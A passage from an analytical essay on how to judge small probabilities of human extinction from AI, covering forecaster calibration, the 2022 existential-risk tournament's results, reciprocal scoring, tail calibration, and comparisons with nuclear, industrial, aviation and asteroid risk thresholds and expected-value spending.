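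Even if the astronomers' calculations were wrong, the length of time humans have survived would limit how high the risk could be. The strictest survival bound allows a natural risk of at most 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 1 in 8,700 a century. If the astronomers have a 1% chance of being badly wrong, this possibility adds at most about 1 in 870,000 to Toby Ord's estimate of one in a million per century. That would roughly double his estimate, whereas the risk in the first example grew a hundredfold. Under the nearly certain bound of 1 in 14,000 a year, the same 1% chance could add as much as 1 in 14,000 a century. Salotti's figure of 2.2 in a trillion is most open to doubt on who would survive an impact, which neither the theory of gravity nor the crater record can help determine.

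### What model uncertainty does to the comparison with AI

Allowing for mistakes changes tiny estimates much more than moderate ones, so it shrinks the most extreme ratios between AI and other risks. Grilo's final estimate for nuclear war is 1 in 2.2 billion over 78 years, and the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI is 8.2 million times as large. A reader who is 99% sure of Grilo's reasoning, and would otherwise accept the superforecasters' 0.074% for nuclear weapons, would put the risk from nuclear war at about 1 in 135,000. The ratio then falls to about 500. If she is only 90% sure, it falls to about 50. To keep the ratio above a million, she would have to put the chance of a mistake below 1 in 220,000, which is hard to justify for a calculation that extrapolates from past wars to one more than 300 times as deadly.

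The superforecasters' 0.38% was their overall probability of extinction, so in principle they had already allowed for the chance that their reasons were bad. Applying the formula to the 0.38% would count the same doubt twice.

The formula shows how sure people must be of an argument if they rely on it alone to put the risk from AI near zero. LeCun's estimate was below 0.01%, and his main argument is that engineers will make AI safe by gradual improvement. If he gave that argument a 10% chance of being wrong, the risk in that case would have to be below 0.1%, which is lower than the superforecasters' median, for his estimate to hold.

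The same reasoning lowers estimates that are close to certainty. If an argument implies a 99.9% chance of extinction, and someone is 90% confident in it and would otherwise put the risk at 10%, her overall estimate is about 91%. That gives humanity about a 1 in 11 chance of survival, compared with 1 in 1,000 if the argument is right.

### Why calibration can't be checked directly

A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. A few hundred forecasts are enough to reveal large errors at that level, but checking much smaller probabilities takes an enormous number of forecasts.

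Suppose a forecaster says that each of *n* independent events has a chance below 1 in 1,000, and none of them happens. If the true chance were exactly 1 in 1,000, the probability of seeing no events at all would be 0.999^*n*. To reject that rate with 95% confidence, this probability has to be at most 5%:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

Showing with 95% confidence that a type of event happens less than 1 time in 1,000 takes about 3,000 forecasts without a single occurrence. For a rate of 1 in a million, it takes about 3 million. Forecasts made in 2022 for 2100 covered 78 years, and testing 3,000 such forecasts one after another would take more than 230,000 years. Researchers could save time by combining many kinds of rare event, such as plane crashes and dam failures, but forecasters might succeed on those because they have good data on planes and dams. A forecaster could also pass the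 test while being far too pessimistic. If she gave a chance of just under 1 in 1,000 to 3,000 events whose true chance was 1 in a billion, almost certainly none of them would happen.

Human survival to 2100 would favour the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% over the AI experts' 3% by only 1.027 to 1 (0.9962 divided by 0.97). That is even weaker evidence than survival would give for 1 in 10,000 over 1 in 10. Someone who had thought the two groups equally credible would then give the superforecasters a 50.7% chance of having been nearer the truth, and would need about 112 such results to reach odds of 20 to 1. Extinction would favour the AI experts by nearly 8 to 1, but almost no one would be alive to use that evidence.

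The choice of scoring rule matters too. Forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a catastrophe happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1 in 1,000 chance gets a penalty of 0.998, and one who gave it 1 in a million gets 0.999998. The Brier score barely distinguishes them, although the first considered the event 1,000 times as likely. Under a logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome, their penalties are 6.9 and 13.8. This discourages careless use of tiny probabilities, but researchers still have to wait for a rare event before they can use the score to identify careless forecasters.

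Forecasters also get little practice at estimating very small probabilities. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, suggest training them in simulated worlds, where they could make many judgements below 1% and see the results. This might teach them to tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000, but it would not show whether the simulated dangers matched the real ones.

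### The tournament's short-run forecasts

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) compares the forecasts with those outcomes. Four of the questions were about the abilities of AI systems. Three covered performance on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the fourth was about when an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The table shows the probability that each group gave to the actual outcome.

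| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. The experts gave each of the four outcomes between 2.2 and 3.7 times the superforecasters' probability. Because all four reflect the same unexpectedly rapid improvement in language models, they can be treated as a single surprise, which favours the experts on AI progress by perhaps 3 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to 1, but only if the outcomes were independent.

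The superforecasters were more accurate on other questions. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, but the experts were further off. The experts expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air in 2024, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the real figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the difference in accuracy between the most and least accurate groups was not statistically significant. Individual forecasters in both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but they did not beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Such questions give forecasters little chance to show that they can foresee a sudden change such as extinction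 from AI.

The most relevant result for extinction is that participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their long-run views. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by accuracy and found no consistent relationship between accuracy and estimates of the risk by 2100. The accuracy scores therefore give no reason to trust 0.38% over 3%, or the reverse. The weak correlation doesn't show that short-run and long-run forecasting skill are unrelated, because 38 questions measure a person's accuracy only roughly.

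Underestimating AI progress probably lowered people's estimates of extinction risk, since AI that arrives sooner has more time to cause harm by 2100. But when superforecasters assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, their median estimate rose only to 1%. Most of the gap between their estimate and estimates of 10% or more comes from beliefs about what advanced AI would do and how people would respond, neither of which is measured by a mathematics test.

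Other evidence suggests that forecasters have trouble with benchmarks in particular. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt from 2021 to 2023, in which progress on MATH was at the far upper end of what AI experts and superforecasters had thought possible. By the second year the machine-learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters still guessed too low. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy also found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks, but had overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. If benchmark scores rise faster than AI's effects on the world, unexpectedly fast progress on benchmarks is weaker evidence of danger.

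The error may not be permanent either. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best result was 40.7%. Forecasts for most other tests were also fairly close, although the Cybench forecast was 20 percentage points too low. AI has continued to advance. The forum post *Hurtling through 2026* reports that several systems got perfect scores at the July 2026 Olympiad, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* finds several models statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy.

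The next large group of forecasting questions will be resolved in 2030. One asks whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the domain experts gave it 9%, so a yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to 1.

### Scoring forecasters by one another's answers

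The tournament used a method called reciprocal scoring for its long-run questions. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a version in which organisers divide good forecasters into two teams and each forecaster tries to predict the other team's median answer. If everyone expects the others to look for the truth, the best way to predict their answer is to look for it too. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the truth as a Schelling point, an answer that people converge on without communicating.

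Other answers can also be stable. In an example from the 2021 paper, Anna, Bob and Charlie must say how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and each wins a prize only if all three agree. They might all answer 500 million after careful modelling, 100 million after a quick search, or zero without any thought. In each case, none of them gains by changing their answer alone. The problem disappears if Bob and Charlie know that Anna will work hard whatever they do, and if everyone believes that careful people will reach the same answer. They then have to do the work too to win.

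The second condition fails for AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, two groups of careful people argued for eight weeks and finished with median estimates of 0.12% and 20%. When careful people disagree this much, a group's median depends mostly on who is in it.

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers later became known. They randomly assigned forecasters to reciprocal scoring, ordinary scoring against outcomes, or no accuracy scoring. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the third. This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder and doesn't distort their answers when the relevant facts are available. Applying this result to extinction requires assuming that the method works equally well where nobody has ever received feedback, and that assumption can't be tested on questions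 with known answers.

The circularity is clearest when forecasters share a bias. If a forecaster believes the risk from AI is 5% but expects the other team's median to be 0.4%, she maximises her score by writing 0.4%. The 2021 paper argues that she has little reason to expect bias from a team of forecasters with good records, but those records come from short-run questions. The 2022 tournament reduced the problem by asking people for their own beliefs separately from their predictions of others' answers. Even so, the score could reward knowledge of AI only to the extent that the group shared it.

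In their 2022 proposal, Karger and colleagues acknowledge that reciprocal scoring measures forecasts against other people's judgements rather than an objective truth. They call it a "silver standard" and advise using it cautiously, alongside questions whose answers can be checked.

In their published paper on the tournament, Karger and colleagues report that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. These participants also gave unusually extreme forecasts on long-run questions but not on short-run ones. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is less risk of embarrassment. That may be right, but someone who expects AI to become dangerous only after 2030 would show the same pattern.

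### The dispute between Taleb and Tetlock

Nassim Taleb, who writes about rare and extreme events, thinks forecasting tournaments are the wrong tool for catastrophes. In 2022 he and two co-authors called the use of superforecasting for extreme risks a "masquerade". Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* on behalf of the research programme that had identified superforecasters. They said the programme was meant to help intelligence analysts with questions that would soon have answers, and was never meant to measure extreme risks. Its designers chose events with a chance of between 10% and 90%. A question about whether a nuclear war would kill 100 million people the next day would have been useless for comparing forecasters, because everyone would have got it right.

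In their reply, Tetlock and colleagues concede that there are good statistical reasons to expect their methods for improving forecasts to help less and less as events become rarer, until the benefit is close to zero. Neither side knew how rare events must be for this to happen, because nobody had tested it. A superforecaster's record is therefore direct evidence that they can tell 20% from 40%, but much weaker evidence that they can tell 0.1% from 1%.

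Hypothetical curves based on earlier results illustrate how much forecasting skill can help. To catch half of all real threats, a superforecaster would raise a false alarm about 16% of the harmless ones, compared with 31% for an ordinary forecaster. To catch 99% of real threats, the false-alarm rates rise to 90% and 96%. Skill therefore makes less difference when missing a threat is unacceptable, as many people feel it is with extinction. False alarms are a bigger problem when real threats are rare. If only one candidate threat in 1,000 is real, a superforecaster who catches half of the real ones would raise about 320 false alarms for each real threat caught, even if the skill seen in the earlier results carried over.

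Tetlock and colleagues also have a strong argument against giving up on probabilities. Taleb recommends precaution against threats that could ruin a whole system, but admits that some alleged threats are frivolous. Deciding which ones to ignore requires judging how likely they are. Otherwise, anybody with a frightening story could block any technology. Tetlock and colleagues give genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider as examples.

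Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, answer that the chance of passing a threshold and the harm to expect beyond it are different things. For a harm whose size is *x*, such as a number of deaths, let P_K be the probability that it exceeds some threshold K. The contribution of those outcomes to expected harm is:

G_K = K × P_K + ∫ P_x dx, with the integral running from K to infinity

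The first term is the probability multiplied by the harm at the threshold. The integral adds the harm beyond the threshold and can be much larger than the first term.

Suppose there is a 1% chance of a war that kills at least 20 million people. If every such war killed exactly 20 million, the expected number of deaths would be 200,000. If one in ten killed 5 billion instead, the expected number would be about 5.2 million. A forecaster who knew that the chance of such a war was exactly 1% could not tell from that alone which figure was right.

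Small errors in a probability can produce enormous errors in the size of the disaster to prepare for when the quantity is fat-tailed, meaning that its extreme values are rare but so large that they dominate the average. For many such quantities, the size that outcomes exceed with probability P is proportional to P^(−1/α), where a smaller α means a fatter tail. Taleb and colleagues say that α is well below 1 for wars and pandemics. If α were 0.5, making the probability ten times too low would make the corresponding size 100 times too high.

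This objection is much weaker for extinction than for wars in general. No disaster can kill more people than exist, so if K is the whole population, the integral is zero and the expected number of deaths from extinction is the population multiplied by the probability of extinction. (Counting the loss of future generations would make the harm much larger, but that loss would also follow from extinction itself.) The exact relation between a disaster's probability and its size must also stop holding before the size reaches the whole population. A yes-or-no forecast of extinction is therefore meaningful even by Taleb's standards, although a forecast that some disaster will kill "at least 10%" of people is not.

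Taleb's doubts about the forecasters are more damaging. Success on short-run questions doesn't show that anyone knows the shape of the tail. Tetlock and colleagues largely agree, but they still expect forecasting to help with early warnings. They ask what a US president would have done differently in autumn 2019 on learning that the chance of a pandemic in 2020 had risen from 1% to 10%. Taleb and colleagues ask whether raising the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would make any practical difference. Both examples are fair, since a tenfold change matters much more than a small one. To choose between the superforecasters' estimate for AI and the AI experts', people would also need to reliably distinguish probabilities that differ tenfold.

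### Calibration in the tails

Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, discuss forecasts that give a probability to every possible size of an outcome, such as tomorrow's rainfall. They cite a proof that no proper scoring rule, meaning one that rewards honest forecasts, can reliably distinguish the true distribution from one with the wrong tail. They extend the result to several scoring rules used together. Two forecasts can differ greatly about very rare outcomes and still get almost the same average scores if they agree about everything else.

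Good calibration overall doesn't guarantee good calibration in the tail, so they propose checking the tail separately. For a high threshold *t* and a larger value *t* + *x*:

P(Y > t + x) = P(Y > t) × P(Y > t + x | Y > t)

The first factor is how often the outcome passes the threshold, and the second is how severe it is when it does. A forecaster can get either one right and the other wrong. Allen and colleagues show that a forecaster can be right on average about how often extremes occur and still badly underestimate their size, because her forecasts don't change with the conditions that make large extremes likely.

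Extinction forecasts can be divided in the same way. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity, so AI ranks higher in their extinction estimates only because of the second factor, severity.

Meteorologists can check severity because they have long records with many days of extreme rain. For extinction risks, smaller disasters such as AI accidents, limited wars and ordinary epidemics provide some evidence on the first factor, because they indicate how often things go wrong. To check the second factor, researchers would need records of many catastrophes that each killed at least a tenth of humanity, so that they could count how many went on to kill everyone. Very few such catastrophes have happened, and neither AI nor nuclear weapons caused any of them.

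## What counts as a small risk

The superforecasters' estimate for AI, 0.38% by 2100, is equivalent to about 1 in 20,500 a year if the risk stays the same for 78 years. Safety regulators, physicists and astronomers have all had to decide how unlikely a disaster must be before people can stop worrying about it, and this estimate is small by some of their standards and large by others.

### Limits on the risk to one person

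Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sorts risks into three regions. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sets the boundaries for members of the public by their yearly chance of death. A risk above 1 in 10,000 that is imposed for the wider good of society is unacceptable, almost regardless of the benefits. A risk below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". A risk between the two is "tolerable", provided that whoever creates it assesses it on the best evidence, reviews it regularly and keeps it as low as is reasonably practicable.

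The estimate for AI falls in the tolerable region, at about half the upper limit and 49 times the lower one. British construction workers faced a similar risk of a fatal accident in 1999/2000, 1 in 21,438. But they choose their job and are paid for it, and HSE allows workers a risk of up to 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the limit for the public.

Even when a risk is tolerable in this sense, operators must adopt any further precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, according to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a withdrawn guide for inspectors of chemical sites. (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable".) By this standard, someone who accepts the 0.38% still has to ask what else AI companies could do to lower it.

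Whether the risk counts as small also depends on when it arises. The superforecasters' estimates for 2030, 2050 and 2100 give a rough yearly risk for each period.

| Period | Average yearly risk of extinction from AI | HSE's region |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2030 | 1 in 8 million | Broadly acceptable |
| 2030 to 2050 | 1 in 67,000 | Tolerable |
| 2050 to 2100 | 1 in 14,000 | Tolerable, but near the limit |

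If the whole 0.38% fell within a single decade, the risk would be about 1 in 2,600 a year during that decade, nearly four times the upper limit. The AI experts' estimate of 3% by 2100 gives about the same yearly figure even when spread over all 78 years. In its consultation draft of *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) tells its inspectors that an operator's case for a period of heightened risk should not rely solely on averaging that risk over a longer time.

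A limit on individual risk has a more basic weakness as a standard for extinction, because it ignores whether people die separately or together. If 8.3 billion people each face a yearly risk of death of 1 in 20,500, the average is about 405,000 deaths a year. That average could come from scattered deaths every year, or from almost every year passing without any deaths and then everyone dying at once. The risk to each person is the same in both cases, but only the second is extinction. HSE recognises that individual risk isn't enough, saying that its individual limits "rarely bite" because public concern usually matters more, and that society rejects some risks, however unlikely, because the consequences are too extreme.

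### Limits on accidents that kill many people

HSE uses a separate criterion for accidents with many deaths. It considers the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from a study of industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames. Ministers judged the risk from those plants to be just tolerable after improvements.

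At 1 in 20,500 a year, extinction from AI would be only a quarter as frequent as this criterion allows. But the criterion is for 50 deaths at one site, and a country with 1,000 sites exactly at the limit would expect such an accident about every five years. A limit for the death of everyone should obviously be stricter. One way to find it is to assume that the tolerable frequency falls as the number of deaths *N* rises:

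F(N) = (1 / 5,000) × (50 / N)^a

The exponent *a* sets how quickly the limit falls as the number of deaths rises. If *a* is 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times as rare. The withdrawn guidance for inspectors used this value for accidents at chemical sites. For 8.3 billion deaths, it gives a limit of 1 in 830 billion a year, and the estimate for AI is about 40 million times higher. Setting *a* to 2 treats one large accident as worse than many small ones with the same total deaths, and lowers the limit to about 1 in 140 billion billion a year.

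No extinction risk that anyone has studied could reliably meet even the first of these limits. The strictest bound inferred from how long humans have survived allows a natural risk of up to 1 in 870,000 a year, about a million times higher than that limit. These limits extend the formula from 50 deaths to 166 million times as many, so a small change in the exponent changes the result by orders of magnitude. HSE warns that the criterion applies directly only to major industrial sites and may not suit even a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. The figure of 1 in 830 billion is therefore very weak evidence of what extinction risk a society would accept.

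Nuclear regulation allows a more direct comparison. Under ONR's draft, the risk of accidents at one site killing 100 or more people, including later deaths from cancer, is unacceptable above 1 in 100,000 a year. Below 1 in 10 million, inspectors are to seek no further improvements. The superforecasters' estimate of the yearly risk that AI kills everyone is about five times the first figure. A nuclear site with that chance of killing 100 people would therefore draw significant attention from ONR, although it might be allowed to keep running for a time if its operator had no practicable way to reduce the risk quickly. The two kinds of estimate differ in quality, since engineers calculate a reactor's risk by tracing its possible faults, while the AI figure is a median of personal judgements, but uncertainty about a risk is hardly a reason to set a looser limit for it.

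Aviation authorities in the United States and Europe require any single failure that would cause a catastrophe to have a probability of less than 1 in a billion per hour of flight. Spread over every hour of 78 years, the 0.38% estimate for AI is about 5.6 in a billion per hour, more than five times that limit. But the authorities set this limit by dividing a target of 1 in 10 million per hour for the whole aircraft among about 100 possible failures, and the estimate for AI is about one-eighteenth of that overall target. Passengers are also exposed only while they are in the air, whereas people could not get away from dangerous AI.

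### The "three in a million"

The best-known limit on an acceptable risk of ending the world comes from the American atomic bomb project. In the 1940s, physicists at Los Alamos asked whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans in an unstoppable chain reaction. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. Kent (2003) writes in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that Buck reported Compton would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been greater than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

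Later accounts differ on the number. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* also gives three in a million as the threshold. Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, gives the calculated odds as "one in three million", which is one-ninth as large.

Neither number seems to have come from a real calculation. In the technical analysis, the physicist Emil Konopinski and his colleagues argued from known physics that a runaway reaction should not be expected. They admitted a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, but they neither estimated the risk nor gave results that anybody could use to estimate it. Hans Bethe, a leading physicist on the project, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Bethe told Horgan in an interview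 that it had never occurred to him that the test would set the atmosphere on fire.

The story is still some evidence of what one scientist would accept. Kent points out that Compton never corrected Buck's account, although it made Compton look as if he had gambled with humanity's future. If three in a million was his limit for a single test, then 0.38% is about 1,270 times that limit, equivalent to running a test at the limit 16 times a year until 2100.

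Compton was also weighing the risk against the danger that Germany would build the bomb first, and he might have set a much lower limit for a test with less at stake. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge to save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing the passenger and two relatives. A sane passenger would refuse, but she might accept a 1% risk in an operation that was likely to save her life. A limit that ignores benefits treats these cases the same, and people disagree about the benefits of AI almost as much as about its risks.

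### Limits derived from radiation policy

Physicists faced Compton's problem again with the Brookhaven collider. Kent complains that they never seriously asked how improbable a catastrophe had to be before the experiment could go ahead. In the first version of its safety paper, one group said that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 on the risk of destroying the Earth left "a comfortable margin of error", but it removed the remark after Kent criticised it. The group that relied on the rate of stellar explosions concluded from its bound, 2 in 100 million over ten years, that the collider could safely run for 500 million years. But running it that long would multiply the bound by 50 million, making it compatible with near-certain destruction.

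Kent derives a limit on extinction risk from British policy on radioactive waste, which at the time required operators to keep reducing the risk of serious harm until it was below 1 in a million a year. The accidents would typically kill fewer than ten people, and he takes five as an example. The world's population was then about six billion, roughly a billion times as many. If the death of a billion times as many people is at least a billion times as bad, the limit must be at least a billion times stricter, which gives 1 in 10^15 a year. Kent then adds future generations. If ten billion people were alive at any time for the next billion years, each living for a century, extinction would prevent about 10^17 lives, and the limit would fall by another factor of ten million, to 1 in 10^22 a year.

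The table compares the estimate for AI with these limits and the ones for industrial accidents.

| Standard | Yearly limit | Estimate for AI divided by the limit |
|---|---|---|
| HSE, 50 deaths at one industrial site | 1 in 5,000 | 0.24 |
| ONR, 100 deaths, unacceptable above this | 1 in 100,000 | 4.9 |
| ONR, 100 deaths, no further scrutiny below this | 1 in 10 million | 490 |
| HSE's 50-death limit extended to 8.3 billion (*a* = 1) | 1 in 830 billion | 40 million |
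| Kent, people alive today | 1 in 10^15 | 49 billion |
| Kent, including future generations | 1 in 10^22 | 490 million billion |

So the same estimate is well within one limit and billions of times above another. Kent's limits are the hardest to defend as working rules. He considers the objection that they ignore benefits. He thinks this is partly fair, since new physics might one day save many lives, but replies that benefits can justify a risk but can't make it negligible. He also considers the objection that nobody could live by such strict rules. He answers that risk limits of 1 in a million are already common, and that researchers could have lowered the bound on the collider's risk considerably if they had taken the problem seriously.

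That answer doesn't go far enough. A limit of 1 in 10^15 is a billion times stricter than 1 in a million, and hardly any safety argument is reliable enough to establish a risk that low. Regulators who applied the limit literally would have to forbid any technology for which someone could describe a route to extinction that was not almost perfectly understood. Kent's reasoning is more persuasive as a test of consistency. He doubts that the authorities would have allowed the collider to run if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people, yet a 2 in 100 million chance of killing six billion also means 120 deaths on average. Someone who accepts the second but not the first needs a reason for treating them differently.

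### Limits for AI companies

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and three of his students proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control, according to the Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025). Tegmark's own estimate is 90%, about 240 times the superforecasters' estimate for extinction, although people could lose control of AI and survive. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* reports that he hopes an approach shared by several companies would create political pressure for safety measures.

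The name "Compton constant" is unfortunate, since Compton's figure was probably a guess. The physicists at Los Alamos had well-tested theories of how nuclei react, but their analysis contained no probability. AI companies have no comparable theory of how a superhuman system would behave. Making them publish their estimates could still expose large disagreements and bad assumptions. But the Compton constant is an estimate of risk, and someone would have to decide how high a risk is acceptable.

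*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) defines a risk threshold as a limit on how much estimated risk is acceptable, and uses the British nuclear limits as an example. (Frontier AI means the most capable systems of the day.) According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), AI developers usually set capability thresholds instead, which are levels of ability at which they must add safeguards. For example, a company might tighten security once its system can help a novice make a pathogen. Capability thresholds are more practical because testers can measure what a system does today, while nobody can measure its probability of causing extinction. But a company can follow every such rule without deciding whether a 0.38% risk is acceptable.

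Many developers also judge a system by its marginal risk, the amount it adds to some baseline, and they choose different baselines. If the baseline is what competitors have already released, every company can truthfully call its own contribution small while the total keeps growing. For example, if ten companies in turn each release a system that adds 0.04 percentage points to the risk of extinction, together they add 0.4 points, slightly more than the superforecasters' whole estimate.

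### Comparison with the background

Astronomers judge a possible asteroid impact partly by whether it stands out from the danger that is always there. The Palermo scale compares the probability *p* of a particular impact with the chance that some other object hits the Earth with at least as much energy in the meantime:

PS = log₁₀(p / (f × T))

*T* is the number of years until the possible impact, and *f* is the yearly frequency of impacts at least that energetic. Astronomers take *f* to be 0.03 × E^(−0.8), where *E* is the energy in megatons of TNT. A score of 0 means the impact is as likely as the background, 2 means it is 100 times as likely, and −2 means it is a hundredth as likely.

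On 18 February 2025, NASA put the chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in December 2032 at 3.1%. An impact would have released about 8 megatons, enough to destroy a city. Impacts of at least that energy happen about once every 176 years, so the chance of such an impact during the 7.8 years before the possible collision was about 4.5%. The score was log₁₀(0.031 / 0.045), or about −0.16. Even at its peak, the threat was slightly smaller than the ordinary risk from all similar objects. Within a week, new observations had lowered the probability to about 0.004%, which gives a score of about −3.

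The Palermo scale is only for asteroids and comets, but the same arithmetic works for AI. The superforecasters put the risk of extinction from natural causes at 0.0043% by 2100, so AI scores log₁₀(0.38 / 0.0043), or about 1.9. The highest score any asteroid has had is 1.10, for Apophis in December 2004, before further observations ruled out the impact. The probability of extinction from AI is an eighth of the peak impact probability for 2024 YR4, but its score is far higher because natural extinction is much rarer than the destruction of an area the size of a city.

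The score is only as reliable as the figure for natural risk. With the loosest survival bound, the score could be as low as −0.17, almost the same as asteroid 2024 YR4's. Astronomers can also recalculate an asteroid's risk after a few more nights of observation, but no observation could change the estimate for AI so quickly or decisively.

Kent describes the view that background risk sets a limit, so a new artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risks people already face or, in a stricter version, smaller than the natural risks they can't avoid. The estimate for AI is 88 times the stricter limit, and it also exceeds the looser one if that counts only nuclear weapons. But passing either test would not prove much, because the result also depends on the size of the other risks. If geologists discovered that volcanoes had a 0.38% chance of killing everyone by 2100, the score for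 AI would drop to about zero, although AI would be no safer and the danger to humanity would be greater than anyone had thought.

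## What expected value says about a small risk

Regulators compare a risk's probability with a fixed limit. An expected-value calculation multiplies the probability by the size of the loss and compares the result with the cost of prevention. With 8.3 billion people alive, a 0.38% chance of extinction is an expected loss of about 31.5 million lives, which can be compared directly with the expected loss from a more likely but smaller disaster.

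A precaution is worth the expected loss it prevents. Gowers's example of the eight million lives assumes a fall of 0.1 percentage points in the risk of extinction from AI. He gave it while explaining why he had agreed to advise the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which Jacob Tsimerman was setting up after winning a Fields Medal.

The starting risk doesn't appear in that calculation, but it affects how plausible the cut is. A cut of 0.1 percentage points would remove a hundredth of the risk if it starts at 10%, but more than a quarter if it starts at the superforecasters' 0.38%. If LeCun is right that the risk is below 0.01%, a cut that large is impossible, and even eliminating the risk would save fewer than 830,000 lives in expectation.

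### Why the largest risk need not come first

The gain from spending money on a risk is the size of the risk multiplied by the fraction of it that the money removes. Suppose a sum of money could cut the 0.38% risk from AI by a hundredth or the 0.074% risk from nuclear weapons by a tenth. Reducing the AI risk would lower the probability of extinction by 3.8 in 100,000 and save about 315,000 lives in expectation, while reducing the nuclear risk would lower it by 7.4 in 100,000 and save about 614,000. The money does more good against the nuclear risk because that risk is about a fifth as large but the money removes ten times the share of it.

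There are reasons to expect such differences, some favoring work on nuclear war and others favoring work on AI. Diplomats know of specific measures against nuclear war, such as taking missiles off high alert, while nobody knows how to make a superhuman AI system safe. But people have worked on nuclear risk for 80 years and may have already taken the easiest measures, whereas early research on AI safety could be unusually productive.

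A large enough ratio between two risks can outweigh any realistic difference of this kind. On Grilo's final estimate for nuclear war, AI is 8.2 million times as likely to cause extinction. Eliminating the extinction risk from nuclear war would then save about four lives in expectation, as would cutting the AI risk by one part in 8 million.

This calculation counts only deaths from extinction. Someone who cares about people alive today should also count disasters that leave survivors, which shrinks the superforecasters' gap between AI and nuclear weapons. They gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and AI a 2.13% chance. If every such disaster short of extinction killed exactly a tenth, the expected deaths would be about 46 million from AI and 39 million from nuclear weapons, a ratio of 1.2 instead of 5. If each killed a quarter, nuclear weapons would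 be the greater danger, with 88 million expected deaths against 68 million from AI.

### What people alive today should pay

Economists put a monetary value on expected deaths using the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. US government agencies use figures of about that size.

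In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025), an economist at Stanford, applies the value people place on avoiding a risk of death to extinction. Avoiding a 1% chance of death would be worth $100,000 to an average American, more than the country's yearly output per person of $85,000. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

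How much to spend also depends on whether spending works. Jones's main case has a 1% risk of extinction that arrives once, in ten years. Safety spending can remove at most half of it, and a sum equal to one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. He gives no weight to future generations. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

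| Change to the main case | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future people count as much as one more present-sized population | 29.5% |

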